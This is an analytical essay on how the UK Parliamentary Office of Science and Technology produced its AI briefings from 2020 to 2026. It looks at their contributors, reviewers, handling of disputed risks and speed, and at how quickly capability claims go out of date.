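Writers usually avoid false balance by giving each view the weight that the evidence supports, but this works better for some AI questions than for others. Researchers can study AI's effect on jobs by counting job advertisements or surveying workers. They have much less evidence on whether a future system would escape control, and counting the experts on each side is a poor substitute. The best an author can do may be to explain what would settle the question and why the experts disagree.

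Many of Maisuria's participants wanted help sorting research. Of the 31 who answered a question about POST's Knowledge Exchange Unit, 21 wanted it to forward academic research to them. One interviewee said that research arriving through the unit felt reputable, and another had the impression that academic work was best left to POST. This trust carries a risk, because staff may assume that somebody has checked a paper's quality and impartiality when the unit has only passed it on.

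### Choices that review cannot make neutral

POST makes some of its most important decisions before reviewers see a draft. Its staff choose one subject over another. A fair briefing on AI and employment was little help to an MP preparing for a debate on AI safety that same month. The authors also decide what the subject covers, whom to interview, and which issues get their own heading rather than a bullet point under "other issues".

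None of these choices is neutral. A briefing on AI and jobs could start with productivity, redundancies or surveillance, and each would give members a different idea of what the problem is. Reviewers may comment on focus, but the interviews end in week five, before the review, and a new section would have to fit into a draft that has probably already reached its 3,600-word limit.

POST also chooses many of the reviewers, mostly from people who have already contributed. An organisation that missed the call for contributions and was not interviewed will probably not see the draft either. The Board and the internal reviewers are best placed to notice that the organisation has been left out.

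## POST's AI briefings from 2020 to 2026

### From single subjects to a general explainer

POST wrote about particular uses and problems of AI before it tried to explain the whole subject. A POSTnote in 2020 covered interpretable machine learning, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand, and another in early 2021 covered AI in healthcare. Later authors have relied on both, because they usually refer readers to earlier briefings instead of repeating them.

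POST published its general guide to AI, *Artificial intelligence* (POSTbrief 57; Gajjar, 2023), on 14 December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The 39-page guide explains how machine learning works, what has driven recent progress and what people worry about.

Gajjar thanks 11 people by name. Seven are academics, and two work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The other two come from the Government Office for Science and the British Computer Society, a professional body. Asterisks mark nine of the 11, along with the POST Board, as external reviewers. The two without asterisks are academics.

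This group is well qualified to advise on a technical guide, but it includes nobody from an AI company. The published text misspells the name of Anthropic's model as "Claud", a harmless error that someone in the industry would probably have noticed. The lack of company contributors matters more when the facts are private. Gajjar notes that outsiders know only what companies disclose about their training data, and relies on articles that suggest much of it came from public websites.

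### How the explainer words disputed matters

Gajjar mentions "potential existential risks" in a list of nine harms and challenges, between false information and data security. A footnote, citing a Cambridge research centre, defines these as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Gajjar does not explain how AI might cause either, or how likely anyone thinks it is. The phrase appears again in a passage on how hard it is to know why a complex model produced a particular output. The chapter on concerns has nine sections, including one on the working conditions of people who label data, but none on extinction.

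The experts' disagreement about future AI is in a different chapter, on perceptions, just after the public opinion survey results. Gajjar writes that experts have "varying opinions on if, how and when" AI could match or surpass people across most mental tasks. Microsoft researchers had claimed that some new models showed more general intelligence than earlier ones, but "others dispute this claim", for which Gajjar cites a *New York Times* article. Gajjar does not say how many experts take each side or what evidence would settle the matter. Gajjar also cites a survey of expert opinion on the future of AI, published in 2016, but uses it to define superintelligence. The survey was old by then, so there was a case for leaving out its numbers.

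The explainer is accurate, impartial and free of false balance, but it gives no view enough space for a reader to judge it. Six weeks before POST published it, the Government had hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of the most advanced models, where 28 countries agreed a declaration. An MP who wanted to know why those governments were worried would have learned little from the explainer.

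Gajjar referred readers to a forthcoming POSTnote for more on these harms. According to POST's *Ansh Bhatnagar* page, that note on the policy implications of AI appeared on 9 January 2024. The key points POST published with it cover security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property, disinformation and democracy, but not existential risk.

### The notes of 2024 and 2025

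The policy note drew on a wider group than the explainer had. POST thanks 19 people and a national centre for AI in colleges and universities. Two of the 19 work for Google or its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and one of them reviewed the draft. Others come from the Trades Union Congress, the Mozilla Foundation and the civil liberties group Liberty. The list includes no government department, although POST normally sends a draft to the department responsible for the subject.

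In the key points, POST also reports that "some stakeholders" think more legislation may be needed, including bans on certain uses of AI. Attributing opinions this way keeps POST neutral, but a member who reads only the key points cannot tell whether "some stakeholders" means two campaign groups or most of the people interviewed.

Two weeks later POST published a note on AI in schools, colleges and universities. *Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment* (Felix and Webb, 2024) lists 18 contributors, 11 of whom reviewed the draft. The reviewers include the Department for Education, a teaching union and an exam board. Another reviewer works for Progressay, a marking tool that the note gives as an example. The finished note describes what the tool does without praising it.

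POST then began to reuse this work. In May 2024 the policy note's author wrote a short Rapid Response on how AI was affecting society. POST names no new interviewees for it, but thanks the people who had helped with its recent AI briefings. That October, POST added four articles on AI to its *Digital technologies* catalogue, covering regulation, education, the workforce and the creative industries. They came from the 2024 horizon scan, in which AI had helped to sort thousands of suggestions from staff and academics.

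AI in mental healthcare was too big a topic for one POSTnote, so POST published two on 31 January 2025. POST's *AI and mental healthcare* (2025) covers opportunities and delivery. Gardiner and Mutebi's *AI and mental healthcare* (2025) covers ethics and regulation, and has 330 references. Gardiner and Mutebi thank 36 people and four teams or public bodies, far more than the 15 interviews a fellow normally has time for. Some of the 36 only reviewed the draft, and others may have helped with both notes. Five of the 17 individual reviewers belong to the same research group on AI governance, so POST heard fewer separate perspectives than the number of reviewers suggests.

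The most useful finding for a legislator is in POST's summary *AI and Mental Healthcare* (2025). In every case of severe harm that the research identified, people had used general companion chatbots for a purpose their makers had not intended. A member who looked only at tools built for the NHS would have missed these cases.

Gardiner and Mutebi are less helpful on how to weigh conflicting evidence. They cite a 2024 survey that identified people with severe mental illness as at high risk of digital exclusion, and a 2023 survey of people with psychosis in which 90% owned a smartphone and 88% were willing to try a mental health app. Both could be right, since someone can own a phone but lack the skills to use a health service on it, but Gardiner and Mutebi don't explain this.

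### Shorter articles in 2026

POST published a POSTnote on AI and employment in December 2025, then several pieces on AI in the summer of 2026, most of them short. Its article on AI and cyber resilience, published on 8 June, cites an April test in which the UK Government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself. A POSTnote begun on the day of that test would not have come out until July.

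The article also contains small errors. It uses the AI Security Institute's current name in one place and its old name, the AI Safety Institute, in another. It dates the Government's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation to February 2024, although POST had earlier dated it correctly to March 2023. A government reviewer would have been well placed to catch these errors, but the article thanks nobody from a government department.

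A Rapid Response on facial age estimation followed on 16 July. Websites use this technology to estimate from a photograph whether someone is old enough to enter. According to the University of Leeds' *School of Law academic advises Parliament on facial age estimation (FAE) technology*, POST staff approached Subhajit Basu, a law professor, in May, and a research and innovation policy fund supported his time. The work therefore took 6.5 to 11 weeks, compared with 13 for a POSTnote.

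Basu handles the accuracy figures well, making clear who produced each number and why the errors matter. The briefing reports a claim by one supplier, Yoti, that its average error is 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. Basu compares this with Home Office guidance, which gives an error of around 2.5 years for the best systems at ages 16 to 18, and cites a warning in a government study that even a small average error could make a 12-year-old look 14.

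The article ends with four questions for Parliament, including whether independent audits should be mandatory and whether immigration decisions need stricter standards. Basu told his university that the key question was how much accuracy, scrutiny and legal accountability to require before relying on the technology for such important decisions. The article's questions are milder, but they let him draw members' discussion towards the safeguards he cares about without making recommendations.

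The table counts the people and organisations that POST thanks in seven briefings, leaving out the authors and the Board.

| Briefing | Format | Contributors thanked | Marked as external reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI explainer, December 2023 | POSTbrief | 11 | 9 |
| Policy implications, January 2024 | POSTnote | 20 | 8 |
| Education, January 2024 | POSTnote | 18 | 11 |
| Mental healthcare: ethics and regulation, January 2025 | POSTnote | 40 | 19 |
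| Cyber resilience, June 2026 | Rapid Response | 9 | None |
| Facial age estimation, July 2026 | Rapid Response | None | None |
| Children's learning, August 2026 | Rapid Response | None | None |

POST still produces full notes on AI. On 20 August 2026 it published *The impacts of screen and AI use on children and young people*, which covers the benefits and risks of children's use of screens and AI and the effects on their development.

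### The article on AI and children's learning

A week after that note, POST published a Rapid Response on how AI affects children's learning in schools. Sandra Leaton Gray, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education who had contributed to the 2024 education note, wrote it. Oliver Bennett, the head of POST, was the parliamentary lead.

Leaton Gray is clearer than most POST authors about how strong the evidence is. She finds it most consistent for tools such as ChatGPT that give pupils feedback and personalised instruction. Studies have reported better engagement and gains in some aspects of literacy, but the effects vary with age, subject and how teachers use the tools. There is more limited evidence that lessons about AI improve pupils' understanding of it. This evidence includes a systematic review of 45 studies, but most studies are short and small, and there is little sign that the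 gains last.

Leaton Gray calls the evidence on creativity, critical thinking and wider development "considerably less certain". She discusses the worry that pupils will let AI do their thinking for them, but says nobody has yet established whether AI increases this in schools. There is no robust evidence linking AI use to brain development. She thinks the main gap is the lack of studies that follow pupils for long enough to establish whether their thinking has improved or only their homework.

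A member could use this in a debate without misleading anyone. It is a better guide to the evidence than a series of sentences beginning "stakeholders suggest", probably in part because the author knows the field well enough to rank the findings herself.

The article ends with six questions for policymakers. One, on how the government might balance benefits and harms when evidence is limited and technology is changing fast, leaves the answer open. Another is what support disadvantaged pupils need to get high-quality AI learning tools, which assumes that they should have them, although the article has just explained how little is known about the long-term effects. Leaton Gray also warns that differences between schools could worsen inequality without "sustained investment" in teachers' training, which is close to a recommendation.

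For this article, POST does not mention several steps of its full method: a public call for contributions, interviews, comments from the Board or the Department for Education, and external review. Some of these may have taken place, and POST describes its research in general as peer-reviewed. But it names only two people for this article, including Bennett, who led the work. He normally does the final check on a briefing, and POST does not say whether anyone else did it here.

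### No briefing on the safety of the most capable models

POST does not appear to have published a briefing devoted to the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models. No such title is listed in its digital technologies catalogue for 2024 or for February 2025 to March 2026, in its list of all research from mid-May to mid-July 2026, or in UK Parliament's *POST*, a feed of the office's publications from August to November. These lists miss some weeks of 2026, and a publication can cover the subject without naming it in the title. The cyber resilience article, for example, has a short section on frontier AI.

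Members could find an introduction to AI safety elsewhere, in a House of Commons Library briefing linked from the Library's *AI regulation in the UK* page. POST's project on the future of AI, due in December 2026, should cover many of the same topics. If it is on time, it will come three years after the explainer and the Bletchley summit.

### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

A POST briefing usually takes three to six months to produce, and each one carries a warning that POST may not update it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a rough idea of how much AI can change in that time in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every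 3.6 months.

Suppose the length of task that the best models can manage kept doubling every 3.6 months. If they could manage a ten-hour task when a fellow started reading, they could manage one of about 18 hours by the end of a 13-week project, or about 32 hours if the work took six months. A year-old briefing would understate the length by a factor of ten.

Software tasks are only part of what AI does, and completing a task twice as long does not make a model twice as useful to a hospital. But the calculation shows which statements in a briefing will go out of date fastest. In 2023, for example, Gajjar wrote without qualification that large language models could not tell whether their output made sense or was accurate, which would badly mislead an MP in 2026. Gardiner and Mutebi were still referring readers to Gajjar's explainer for details of AI technologies more than a year after it appeared.

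Claims about law and ethics last longer. In June 2026 POST still described the Government's policy as a "pro-innovation approach", as it had in January 2024. Concerns about bias, privacy and who is responsible for a mistake also remain, though new capabilities can make them more pressing.

Evidence about people can also change slowly. In 2024 Felix and Webb reported that only a small number of studies had assessed how well AI teaching tools worked. Two and a half years later Leaton Gray found more research, but the studies were still mostly small and short. By contrast, Felix and Webb's statement that AI could pass some school and university assessments "in some circumstances" almost immediately had to be read as a description of AI at the time they wrote it.

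### What POST has done about speed

POST has mainly responded by publishing shorter articles and getting outside academics to write them. Basu's article saved between two and six weeks. It probably saved POST more staff time than that, since a professor already knows the literature that a fellow spends three weeks reading. However, readers depend more on one person's judgement.

Rapid Evidence Assessments involve a more thorough search, so their authors are less likely to miss an important paper. Three years after the first trials, POST still describes the format as a pilot on its website. It may suit questions on which studies have been published, such as AI's effect on pupils, but it would be less useful for a model released last month.

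Bennett lists faster evidence synthesis and AI tools among the developments that could help POST meet growing demand. POST already lets staff use AI as an aid, but according to the published AI statement it shares with the Commons Library, "expert (human) staff" write and peer review every publication. Basu's article does not quite fit that description, since POST thanks him as its author and he works for a university. None of the three Rapid Responses includes a note on whether the author used AI.

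AI could shorten the reading and drafting, but even if a fellow could produce a perfect draft in a day, a POSTnote would still need about five weeks for internal review, external review and final checks. POST could shorten these stages, but they give departments and critics a chance to point out mistakes. AI might be more useful for updating old briefings, for example by flagging statements about capability that new evidence has made out of date, though a person would still have to decide what to change.

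### Who cites the briefings

Bennett counted 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings that cited POST between January and July 2025, but these cover every subject, so the total is little guide to how often POST was cited on AI. Three members cited POST in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools, when its POSTnote on AI in education was 18 months old.

A citation shows that a member, or someone working for them, saw POST's work and found it worth quoting, but the member may already have made up their mind. Felix and Webb reported both that AI could reduce teachers' workloads and that relying on it too much might weaken pupils' writing, so supporters and opponents of AI in schools could each quote them accurately. A committee might cite a briefing only for a definition.

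To show that a briefing had influence, someone would have to trace a particular amendment or committee recommendation back to it, then ask the people involved what they would have done without it.
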